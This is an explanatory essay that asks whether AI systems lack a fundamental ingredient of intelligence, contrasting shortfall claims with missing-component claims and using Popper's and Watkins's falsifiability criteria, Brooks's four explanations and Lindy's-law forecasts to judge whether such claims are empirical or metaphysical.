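# Do AI Systems Lack a Fundamental Ingredient of Intelligence? The Argument, and Whether It Is Metaphysical or Empirical

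## The dispute and the terms it uses

Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether present artificial intelligence (AI) is merely weaker than human intelligence or is missing something that any intelligence needs. Both views are pessimistic about current AI and are easy to confuse, but they call for different evidence.

"AI is still well below us" is a shortfall claim, a claim that present systems perform below human level by some amount. Anyone can check it by giving people and machines the same work and comparing the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the comparison in units of time. The researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks and then estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. They call that length the model's 50% time horizon. The size of a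 shortfall measured this way can change from one model to the next. AI companies make shortfall claims about their own products. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that in AI research the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". That sentence leaves open whether a later model will catch up.

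"AI lacks what makes intelligence possible" is a missing-component claim. It holds that general intelligence requires some X, that a class of systems lacks X, and that those systems cannot gain X through further development of the same kind. A low test score does not establish this, just as a twelve-year-old's doing worse than an engineer on an engineering exam does not show that the child lacks a faculty engineers have. A high score does not refute the claim by itself either, since a defender can reply that the task never needed X. The defender has to argue that intelligence needs X and give a reason to think that systems of this kind cannot acquire it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a version of the claim that covers every machine that will ever exist. They accept that failures on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not vindicate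 so broad a thesis, because those failures are facts about particular tests.

### How a large language model works

Most of the dispute concerns large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. The network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

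Developers train the network in stages. In pre-training they run it over an enormous body of text and compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows. They try to make the average error, or loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters, $N$ for the number of tokens, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the network gave that token. If the network gave the correct token a probability of one half, that position adds 0.69 to the sum; if it gave one hundredth, the position adds 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The network acquires whatever grammar or geography it has because doing so lowers the loss, not because anyone writes it in by hand.

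A pre-trained network continues text rather than answering questions, so developers train it further. In training by human feedback, people pick the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the LLM until its answers score well with the second network. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a program replaces the human judge. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or programming task, the program checks the results, and training raises the probability of the steps that led to correct ones. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, describes pre-training and reinforcement learning as the two stages of training in Wallstreetcn's *Google Gemini head explains* (2024). Reinforcement learning has also produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. According to OpenAI's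 *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026), such models have been at the core of AI's improvement for the last two years.

Once training ends, the developer normally freezes the parameters. The model can still use the text in a conversation, but the conversation does not change the parameters. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, for example, on 9 November 2026, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives its knowledge cutoff as June 2026 and its earliest retirement date as November 2027. The model can take in a million tokens at a time, so a user can tell it about events in July, but the next user must tell it again. Continual learning is lasting change in what a system knows or can do that comes from experience while it is in use.

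### Scaling, harnesses and AGI

Scaling means improving a system by giving it more computing power, data or parameters while keeping its basic design the same. Developers have found that this lowers the loss along fairly regular curves, which they call scaling laws. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the word "law". R&D World reports that he compares the curves to Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip. Moore's law was also an observation, and he says it ran out.

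The missing-component claim is that more of the same will not supply X, but it is not always clear what counts as the same. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems can use the same network that pre-training produced, yet it is not simply more text prediction. A critic who said in 2022 that scaling would fail now has to decide whether a reasoning model is a scaled-up LLM or something else.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed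 most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself. So progress can speed up without faster growth in computing power. Outsiders cannot judge whether the changes behind the acceleration were refinements or new kinds of part, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts. It might save notes to a file and return them to the model the next day, run code the model writes, or let it try again after an error. Developers improve models and harnesses together. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it also updated the harness of Codex, its coding product, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes faster computer use to the new model and harness together. In Unsupervised Learning's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual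 Learning*, Vinyals argues that developers need to optimise the model and the surrounding system jointly, and that models will eventually write their own harnesses. This matters for claims that AI systems lack some component. If a model retains nothing between sessions but its harness stores notes and feeds them back, whether "the system" lacks memory depends partly on whether the harness counts as part of it.

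The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to an artificial system that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks a human can, but people who use it disagree widely about how capable the system must be. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's long-standing definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The article's headline repeats the words that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used to close the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia has said that AGI already exists, but R&D World notes that he meant an AI agent able to create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), considers the term a misnomer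 because humans are specialised and only seem general to themselves.

Even "general intelligence" and "AGI" may not mean the same thing. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, criticizes one prominent argument that AGI has arrived for shifting from the first term to the second. Two people can therefore agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### What leading systems can do in late 2026

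The newest models can do some work that experts find hard but are unreliable at some that experts find routine. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. It also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots on a simulated two-arm robot, by Anthropic's account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. In a biology exercise with expert teams, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said that they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. But the system card on that exercise, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the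 novelty of small variations on existing work. OpenAI followed on 17 November with *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which offers Astra for a user's hardest projects. On questions about real spreadsheets and reports, Astra got 62.5% right on all five attempts and got the rest wrong at least once, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Most of these figures and claims come from companies describing their own products. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report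 that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also becoming harder to measure.

### The parties and the charge

As Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* paraphrases him, LeCun regards LLMs as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence because they cannot predict the consequences of actions. He wants to build "world models" that can. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, Vinyals says he would probably have called today's models AGI had he seen them seven years ago, but that they still lack the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs. Landgrebe and Smith hold that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the complex systems that produce intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue in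 a 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that AGI is already here by reasonable standards.

The three sceptical positions differ more than the shared word "missing" suggests. Vinyals, in those remarks, names an ability that current models lack, but he does not say that they can never get it. LeCun does say something like that about LLMs, but he is trying to build a machine that would have what they lack. Landgrebe and Smith hold that no machine could have it. If a system built on LeCun's plan matched an educated adult in every area, he would have succeeded and they would have been proved wrong.

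Opponents of the missing-component claim make one of two objections. Some say it is a fallacy to conclude from AI's current failures, or from its differences from the brain, that it lacks something essential. Chen and his co-authors make a version of this argument. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, they distinguish what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have because of evolution, and they hold that intelligence does not require a body.

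Others call the claim metaphysics presented as science. "Metaphysical" can mean here that no observation could refute the claim, or that the claim concerns what a thing is by nature, as when someone says that a program does not really understand, however well it performs. A claim about a thing's nature may still have testable consequences, so it can be metaphysical in the second sense without being metaphysical in the first. Neither sense implies a belief in something non-physical. Landgrebe and Smith describe themselves as strict materialists, and they present their thesis as a claim about which mathematical models people can obtain. The charge may well hold against some versions of the missing-component claim and not others, because they differ in what they say is missing and in which machines they say must lack it.

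## Being far from human level and lacking a component

A critic who calls AI "far from human level" may mean that present systems perform much worse than people, or that many years will pass before any system performs as well. A shortfall claim is only about performance. To state one exactly, the critic has to name a system, a group of people, a set of tasks and a way of scoring the results. The shortfall is the gap between the two scores:

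$$d = \text{score of the people} - \text{score of the system}$$

Choosing different tasks can change both the size and the sign of $d$. A chess program, for example, beats every human at chess but cannot cook. Predicting when the gap will close requires repeated measurements of $d$, not just today's value, and an assumption about how the trend will continue.

The argument for the missing-component claim has three premises. Let $X$ be the component and $C$ the class of systems said to lack it.

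1. Necessity: general intelligence requires $X$.
2. Absence: the systems now in $C$ lack $X$.
3. Permanence: no further development within $C$ will supply $X$.

It follows that no system in $C$ will ever be generally intelligent.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Without the necessity premise, $X$ might be something that humans use but machines don't need, just as aeroplanes don't need flapping wings. If the permanence premise is dropped, the argument shows only that present systems are not generally intelligent, and the next release might be. Oriol Vinyals makes only this weaker claim in his remarks about learning from experience.

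How much the conclusion matters depends on how the defender defines $C$. Suppose $X$ is lasting learning and $C$ is the class of LLMs whose parameters stay frozen after training. The claim that systems in $C$ will permanently lack $X$ is then safe, because an LLM whose parameters are unfrozen is no longer in $C$. But a developer can unfreeze them by changing one step in the procedure, so the conclusion has little bearing on the future of AI. If $C$ also includes LLMs whose parameters keep changing in use, the conclusion matters far more, but the defender has to show that no such system could learn well enough.

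$X$ also has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. It is plausible that intelligence requires "understanding" if the word means being able to use an idea in an unfamiliar setting, and it may seem obvious that AI systems lack understanding if the word means consciously grasping the idea. An argument that switches between these meanings doesn't show that AI systems lack something intelligence requires.

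### How the claim changes with its scope

The narrowest version of the claim is about one model, and the developer's next release may make it irrelevant. A claim that all LLMs permanently lack a component is harder to defend, because it has to hold even with longer training, images and sound, reinforcement learning and better harnesses. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AGI safety at the nonprofit Astera Institute, counts all of these additions as part of the LLM approach and predicts that none of them will turn it into AGI.

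Yann LeCun's objection also applies only to LLMs. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning, while Gary Marcus expects them to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. Marcus therefore objects to deep learning on its own, a wider class than LLMs.

The failures of neural networks provide little evidence that all digital computers lack an ingredient of intelligence, since a program of some other design might succeed. Defenders of that claim have to identify something that no program can have. Those who extend the claim to all artefacts must also explain why nature can produce intelligence and engineers cannot. Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody can obtain the mathematical models that engineers would need. Critics with narrower targets can use the brain as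 evidence for their view. Byrnes treats the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as proof that a better learning algorithm remains to be found.

These classes are nested, since every LLM is a deep-learning system, deep-learning systems run on digital computers, and computers are artefacts. The claim that no artefact can be generally intelligent therefore implies that no LLM can be, but not the reverse, so the wider claim cannot be more probable than the narrower one. The wider claim is also easier to refute, because a generally intelligent program of an entirely new design would refute it without refuting the claim about LLMs. A generally intelligent LLM would refute the claim about LLMs and every wider one.

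### Four explanations for the same shortfall

In *The relationship between matter and life*, an essay for *Nature*, Rodney Brooks (2001), a roboticist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked why models of living things, including attempts at artificial minds, never worked as well as the originals. Engineers could put a few parameters into a program and get accurate predictions about fluids, planets or nuclear explosions. Brooks considered four possible reasons for the difference, one of which was a missing component.

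One possibility Brooks considered was that researchers had a few parameters wrong. Neural networks might work better, for example, with five layers of neurons than with the three then standard. Brooks thought this unlikely, because somebody would already have stumbled on a combination that worked much better, and rapid progress would have followed.

Another possibility was that the models were too simple, meaning that researchers already had all the ideas and parts but had not yet combined enough of them in one model. He doubted that this could be true of so many different aspects of biology at once.

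He was more open to the idea that AI lacked computing power, because chess offered a precedent. The essential ideas behind Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, were already in the program MacHack in 1965. MacHack could process a few thousand possible moves per second, while Deep Blue could process 200 million. Kasparov said that Deep Blue played as though it had a plan, but it had no strategic planning stage, only a very deep and fast search. A critic who said in 1990 that chess programs lacked planning would have been right, but a program didn't need planning to beat Kasparov.

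The last possibility was that the models lacked something fundamental that nobody had yet imagined. Brooks compared this to simulating elastic objects falling and colliding but leaving out mass. The falls look right at first, but the collisions look wrong, and a faster computer would only produce the wrong collisions sooner. A missing component can also escape notice, since the lack of mass wouldn't show up in a test that used only falling objects.

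Brooks divided this possibility in two. Living things might contain "new stuff", an ingredient outside current scientific understanding. He cited the physicist Roger Penrose, who had suggested that quantum effects in tiny structures inside nerve cells might explain consciousness, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested that a new basic property of matter might explain it. Alternatively, the missing thing might be "new mathematics", a way of describing ordinary matter that nobody had found. Brooks imagined scientists in an isolated society who find a working computer but have no concept of computation. They would probably have to reinvent the concept before they could explain the machine, though a good late-nineteenth-century mathematician could have learned it in a few days. Researchers had already tried chaos theory, catastrophe theory and several other techniques as the missing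 mathematics, but none had improved the models as much as they had hoped.

Whether the missing ingredient is new mathematics or new stuff affects the scope of the claim. A programmer could presumably write new mathematics into a program, so its absence would be a limitation of existing programs, not of computers. New stuff might be out of reach for any digital computer, yet available to an artefact made from the right materials. In *The Deep Question*, an interview with the website Edge, Brooks says that he is not talking about anything "outside of biology or chemistry". In *Living Machines*, the abstract of a seminar talk, Brooks (2002) still only asks whether researchers "are missing something fundamental" about how living things are organised.

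His reason for dismissing wrong parameters, "Somebody would have found it by now," was weak because it counts against any undiscovered improvement, including the new mathematics to which he gave most of his attention. Networks with many more than three layers did later become the basis of deep learning. That success does not fit neatly into one of his categories, since it also took far more data and computing power and better training methods.

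### Beliefs about components and beliefs about dates

A person can think that LLMs lack something essential and still expect AGI fairly soon, as Byrnes does. In 2025 he said it was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, though he added that nobody really knows. He sets a demanding standard for AGI, which should be able to do things like found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He expects that LLMs will never manage that, partly because he doubts that they can keep building on their own new discoveries the way humans do.

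He thinks the missing component is a fairly simple learning algorithm that the human cortex uses and nobody yet understands. He argues that the instructions for the whole brain have to fit into a small genome, and that evolution had little time to change the design after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People with that same brain design went on to develop farming, science and rockets. If the missing component is one compact idea, researchers might find it at any time.

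Byrnes supports the early end of his range by pointing to the speed of recent changes. LLMs hardly existed in 2018, and GPT-4 came out in 2023. Deep learning was a marginal field as late as 2012. He supports the late end with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. His position also faces the objection Brooks raised against the wrong-parameters explanation, that somebody would already have found a much better approach if one existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs seldom lie undiscovered for years after they become possible, but it does happen, and wheeled suitcases are one of his examples. Such cases show only that his position is possible.

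He also expects AGI to arrive suddenly. He thinks the new approach could far surpass humans within two years of becoming good enough to look relevant, because it would need little computing power and little further research. On this view, slow progress on the missing component offers little reassurance, since outsiders might see few signs of success until shortly before AGI arrives.

Byrnes does not expect LLMs to stop improving, either. He used to say that they would "plateau" but dropped the word because chess engines also keep getting better at chess. LLMs could likewise keep closing measured shortfalls without ever acquiring what he thinks they lack. In an interview in early 2026, he said he had never held a strong view on how far they would get, and supposed that their present abilities would have surprised him.

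The table uses 2050 as the dividing line because Byrnes's range ends there.

| | AGI by 2050 | AGI after 2050, or never |
|---|---|---|
| **LLMs lack a necessary component** | Byrnes | Landgrebe and Smith, who say the same of all machines |
| **LLMs lack no necessary component** | Chen and his co-authors, who say that AGI is already here | A possibility in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*: political intervention delays AI |

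The source in the bottom right-hand cell is the least committed to its position. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a forum post, argues that trends in benchmarks and revenue should carry more weight than surveys of forecasters. It does not predict a long delay, but it treats political intervention as a serious possibility, and intervention could delay AI even if nothing were technically missing. Computer chess is a clearer example of a long wait with no component missing, since according to Brooks the essential ideas were in place 32 years before Deep Blue's victory.

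Which column someone falls in also depends on the year that divides the columns. If that year were 2030 instead of 2050, Byrnes would move to the right-hand column even though his views were the same. Evidence that AI is commercially successful does not settle which row is correct. In reply to that post, Yarrow Bouchard pointed out that revenue growth is also compatible with an investment bubble, or with narrow applications that are useful but will not lead to AGI soon.

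### How long a missing paradigm might take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander responds to people who argue that LLMs cannot become AGI, that AGI therefore needs a new paradigm (a new basic approach to building AI), and that it must be too far off to worry about. He grants everything except the last step for the sake of argument. He then asks how large the new paradigm would have to be and how long ago researchers last made an advance of that size.

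He uses Lindy's Law to turn the time since the last advance into a forecast. The law is a rule of thumb that something will last, on average, about as long again as it already has. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), he defends it as the default in "conditions of true ignorance". He imagines a visitor walking past a geyser with a sign that gives the time since its last eruption. If it erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is quite likely. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is unlikely, because the visitor would have to have arrived at the very end of an enormous gap.

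The mathematics follows from one assumption, that the visitor arrives at a random point in the gap between two events. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If $t$ years have passed, the visitor will wait more than $s$ further years only if the whole gap is longer than $t+s$. That means the fraction already passed must be smaller than $t/(t+s)$, so

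$$P(\text{no advance in the next } s \text{ years}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

Setting this to one half gives $s=t$, so the median wait equals the time already passed. Setting it to three quarters gives $s=t/3$, so there is a 25% chance of the advance coming within a third of that time. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, dates from 2017, nine years ago, so the next advance of its size has a median wait of nine years and a 25% chance of arriving within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median wait of 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

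He concludes that even someone who thinks LLMs are a dead end should give the new paradigm about a 25% chance of appearing within three to five years. But the same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance as large as the transformer will take more than 27 years, and a 10% chance that it will take more than 81. So his figures are as good a reason not to count on early AGI as they are not to dismiss it.

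Alexander thinks the true wait is probably shorter. Later discoveries may be harder, but the number of AI researchers has grown very fast, and AI systems may soon contribute too. He also expects little delay between inventing a new paradigm and using it fully. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. This last point assumes the new paradigm could make good use of the same hardware.

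He suggests that forecasters can extrapolate current progress whether or not LLMs are enough. AI companies have little reason to switch to other approaches while scaling still works. If it stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the alternatives researchers had already proposed, and then progress at the old rate. That would be reasonable if one of those proposals contained the missing component, but if what is missing is something like Brooks's unimagined mathematics, no company has it ready to try.

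The forecast depends heavily on which past advance someone chooses for comparison. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron (1967), an early layered neural network, and the step-by-step reasoning that models now use before they answer (2024). Applying his formula to those dates gives very different results.

| Needed advance is as large as | Years since then | 25% chance within | Median wait | 75% chance within |
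|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The forecast therefore depends on the scope of the missing-component claim. A critic who rejects only LLMs needs to replace an idea from 2017, while one who rejects all neural networks needs to go back beyond 1967. Alexander thinks the broader rejection is probably wrong, because the brain is itself a neural network. Even with the right row of the table, the formula gives the time until the next large advance, which may not be the one that supplies $X$. The next idea as important as the transformer might greatly improve robotics without supplying $X$.

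The formula also assumes that nobody has any idea what the rate of discovery is. Suppose instead that someone had good reason to think that advances as large as the transformer arrive at random, once every nine years on average. The chance of none in the next $s$ years would then be $e^{-s/9}$. That gives a 28% chance of an advance within three years, close to Alexander's 25%, but only a 5% chance of waiting more than 27 years, compared with 25% under his formula.

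A more basic assumption is that the advance will come eventually, since $t/(t+s)$ falls towards zero as $s$ grows. Landgrebe and Smith deny this for AGI. Someone who gives them an even chance of being right has to halve every probability of arrival, which leaves 12.5% within three years and 25% within nine. Alexander's argument is therefore a reply to people who infer a long delay from a missing paradigm, but not to those who claim that no paradigm could ever supply what is missing.

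He also writes as if one new paradigm would be enough. If AGI needs two new components, each with an independent nine-year median wait, the chance that both arrive within nine years is $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. The chance that both arrive within three years is one in sixteen, and the median wait for the pair is about 22 years. Assuming independence may be too pessimistic, because growth in research or help from AI could bring both components forward together. It may also be too optimistic, if researchers can't begin on one component until they have found the other. If there are instead two independent routes to AGI, each with a nine-year median wait, and only one needs to succeed, the chance of success within nine years rises to three quarters.

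## What makes such a claim empirical or metaphysical

Any forecast of when researchers will find a missing component assumes that they could recognise it. Some versions of the missing-component claim give no way to recognise it, and those versions most deserve to be called metaphysical. But people also use "metaphysical" for claims about what a thing is by nature, and some of those claims are easy to test.

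### Two senses of "metaphysical"

"Water is H₂O" is a claim about what water is by nature, but it can still be tested. Chemists might have found that water contains no hydrogen.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar case for AI, a machine now known as Blockhead. A large team has written, in advance, a sensible reply to anything a questioner might say, and the machine looks up the replies. The claim that an LLM is really a Blockhead is a claim about what kind of thing an LLM is. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, treat it as a null hypothesis, a default assumption that evidence could overturn, and they argue that the evidence does. LLMs can repeat long passages of their training text, but they can also blend patterns from it into something new.

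A claim can also be untestable even if it isn't about the nature of anything. "An LLM will one day write a great novel" is only about what will happen, but it has no deadline, so no number of bad novels could refute it.

The claim that a program does not really understand, no matter how well it performs, is metaphysical in both senses. The philosopher Edward Feser's claim that computers are by their essence not intelligent is about their nature, but that alone does not make it untestable.

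### What a claim forbids

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. He called this property falsifiability. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable because the day might be dry, whereas "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" fits any weather. Popper also held that a theory is more informative about the world when it rules out more possible observations.

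Scientific laws usually have the form "all A are B". No number of black ravens can prove that all ravens are black, since the next one might be white, but a single white raven would refute the law. One white raven would also verify the statement "there are white ravens", but no search could refute that statement, because nobody can look everywhere and at all times. Popper therefore classed pure "there is" statements, which name no place or time, as metaphysical in the sense of untestable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, this was one reason he rejected the view that scientific statements are those people can verify, since that view would make "unicorns exist" a scientific statement.

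Popper's example, quoted in the forum post *Karl Popper summoning demons*, is the theory that there is some sequence of Latin couplets which, recited in the right way at the right time and place, will make the Devil appear. Anyone could recognise success, because the Devil in this theory has two small horns and a cloven hoof. But a failed attempt can't refute the theory, because there is always another sequence to try.

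"There is some ingredient that AI lacks" has the same defect. If a model fails an exam, the missing ingredient explains the failure, and if it passes, one can say the exam did not require the ingredient. "LLMs lack X, so they will fail task T at any scale" is testable because it rules out an LLM of any size doing T, and anyone can try to build one that does. Regular success at T would refute the claim. A single lucky answer would not, because Popper required a refuting effect to be reproducible.

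The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), used mermaids to show why it matters whether a claim specifies where to look. Suppose there is a mermaid in a certain region. Someone who searches the whole region will find her, and someone who searches a random tenth of it has a 10% chance. If the area searched stays the same size while the region grows without limit, the chance falls toward zero. So the claim that a mermaid exists somewhere, with no region specified, gives an observer no reason to expect to see one.

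The same reasoning shows how much an unsuccessful search should change someone's mind. Suppose that someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a lake does or does not contain a mermaid. If a search covers a fraction $f$ of the lake and finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{mermaid} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{0.5\,(1-f)}{1-0.5f}$$

After a search of 90% of the lake, the probability is about 9%. After 10%, it is still 47%. In an endless ocean, the fraction searched, $f$, is effectively zero, so the probability stays at 50% however long the search goes on.

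If a critic lists ten abilities and says that AI lacks exactly one of them, researchers can test the claim by checking each ability. If the claim starts at even odds and each ability is equally likely to be the missing one, showing that a model has nine of them lowers the probability that the critic is right to 9%. A critic who says only that something is missing gives researchers no such list to check, so the same nine results would lower the probability much less.

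### Claims that for every A there is some B

Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted. Watkins called them "all-and-some" statements and discussed them in *Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics* (1958). One example is "every substance has some solvent". Failing to dissolve a substance does not refute the statement, because another solvent may work, and dissolving one does not prove it, because there are still other substances to try. Banno (2020), in an online summary of the paper, gives another example, the doctrine that every event has a cause. Nobody can check every event, and failing to find a cause does not show that there was none.

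Watkins set out four forms of statement, which differ in what observation can do to them. The examples here are about LLMs.

| Form | Example | Can observation verify it? | Can observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something happened at a stated place and time | "This LLM solved this puzzle here today." | Yes | Yes |
| All | "No LLM will ever solve this puzzle." | No | Yes |
| There is | "Some LLM will solve this puzzle at some time." | Yes | No |
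| For every A there is some B | "For every puzzle, some LLM will solve it at some time." | No | No |

The unnamed-ingredient claim belongs in the bottom row once it covers AI systems in general. It then means that every AI system lacks some ingredient of intelligence, though not necessarily the same one. Researchers can't refute this by showing that a system has memory, since the system may lack something else, or prove it by showing that a system has no memory, since the next system may be different.

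Saying that every AI system lacks some ingredient of intelligence is weaker than saying that there is one ingredient they all lack. A critic who says that one model lacks memory and the next lacks planning has not yet identified anything that all AI systems lack.

Watkins also used mothers to show how an all-and-some statement can become testable. An investigator can test "Everybody has a mother" by tracing a person's life back to the umbilical cord that joined them to her. In principle, the investigator could find that the life began in a test tube with no cord. A lonely person cannot refute "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere", because the statement includes no way to find the soul-mate. Similarly, the unnamed-ingredient claim becomes testable if the critic says how to find out what each system lacks and what that system will be unable to do as a result.

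The claim does rule out a generally intelligent machine if its defenders say in advance what a machine would have to do to count as one. But then it predicts only that no AI will do those things. The missing ingredient adds nothing to that prediction, because any system that falls short of general intelligence trivially lacks something that general intelligence requires. If defenders instead cite the missing ingredient to deny that a successful machine is intelligent, the claim no longer rules out even that machine.

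Optimists about scaling can make claims with the same weakness. "For every task a person can do, there is some size of LLM that can do it" is an all-and-some statement, and a failure doesn't refute it because the model may just be too small. It becomes testable if the optimist names a task and a maximum size. Someone who says no LLM of any size will ever do a named task takes a bigger risk of being refuted than someone who says a large enough one eventually will.

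A sentence's form does not always settle whether it is testable. Mongin (2008), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, gives a counterexample from economics. Economists often assume that for every consumer there is some utility function (a numerical score for each option) that the consumer's choices maximise. This looks like an all-and-some statement, but some behaviour contradicts it. If a person with settled tastes strictly prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, no set of scores can fit, because tea would have to score higher than itself. So even a claim about an unnamed ingredient could be testable if the critic said enough about what the ingredient must be like.

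### Why a list of failures is weak support

Critics often support the missing-component claim with examples of AI systems making absurd mistakes. Each mistake fits the claim, but Watkins argued that fitting examples give a claim very little support. He based his main argument on a puzzle that the philosopher Carl Hempel discovered. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A white shoe is neither black nor a raven, so it is an instance of the second statement and ought to support the first. Hempel accepted that it does. Watkins thought this showed that instances are too easy to find to be strong evidence.

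His advice was to look for exceptions. Someone who wants to know whether all swans are white should ask the keeper of a swannery whether he has ever seen one that wasn't, because a keeper who has seen hundreds of thousands of white swans may also have seen a black one. Testing a claim that AI systems lack an alleged component similarly means asking how hard anyone has tried to get a model to do what it supposedly cannot do. A serious attempt to produce one success tells us more than a hundred failures collected from ordinary use.

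### Untestable claims can be meaningful and useful

Popper thought untestable claims could be meaningful. The logical positivists, a group of philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s, wanted to dismiss metaphysics as meaningless, but he offered falsifiability only as a way to tell empirical science from other kinds of statement. The denial of a meaningful statement is also meaningful. If "there are no white ravens" makes sense, so does "there are white ravens", even though only the first is falsifiable. Popper also thought speculative ideas had helped science, as with atomism, the doctrine that matter consists of tiny particles, which philosophers held long before anyone could test it.

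Watkins went further and argued that all-and-some statements can guide research. "Every substance has some solvent" fits every possible observation, but it contradicts the testable theory that gold is insoluble. So a chemist who accepts the general statement will reject that theory and keep looking for a solvent. The philosophers D'Agostino and Jarvie credit Watkins with bringing out this side of Popper's thought, which Popper had not yet stressed.

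Watkins also described a man looking for a cure for a disease. Three years of hard research without success would refute the claim "There is a cure that three years' hard research would discover", and a sensible person might then give up. No amount of unsuccessful research would refute "There is a cure", so someone who believes it may keep searching all his life. Watkins thought that such stubbornness is sometimes better for science. The belief that intelligence depends on some undiscovered principle could lead a researcher to find one, as Rodney Brooks hoped someone would when he wrote about new mathematics. But the belief's usefulness as a motive is not evidence that the principle exists.

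### Why one test rarely decides the matter

Even a claim that forbids something makes predictions only when combined with other assumptions. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which one. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine wrote, in a passage that Watkins quotes, that our statements about the world "face the tribunal of sense experience not individually but only as a corporate body". Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem.

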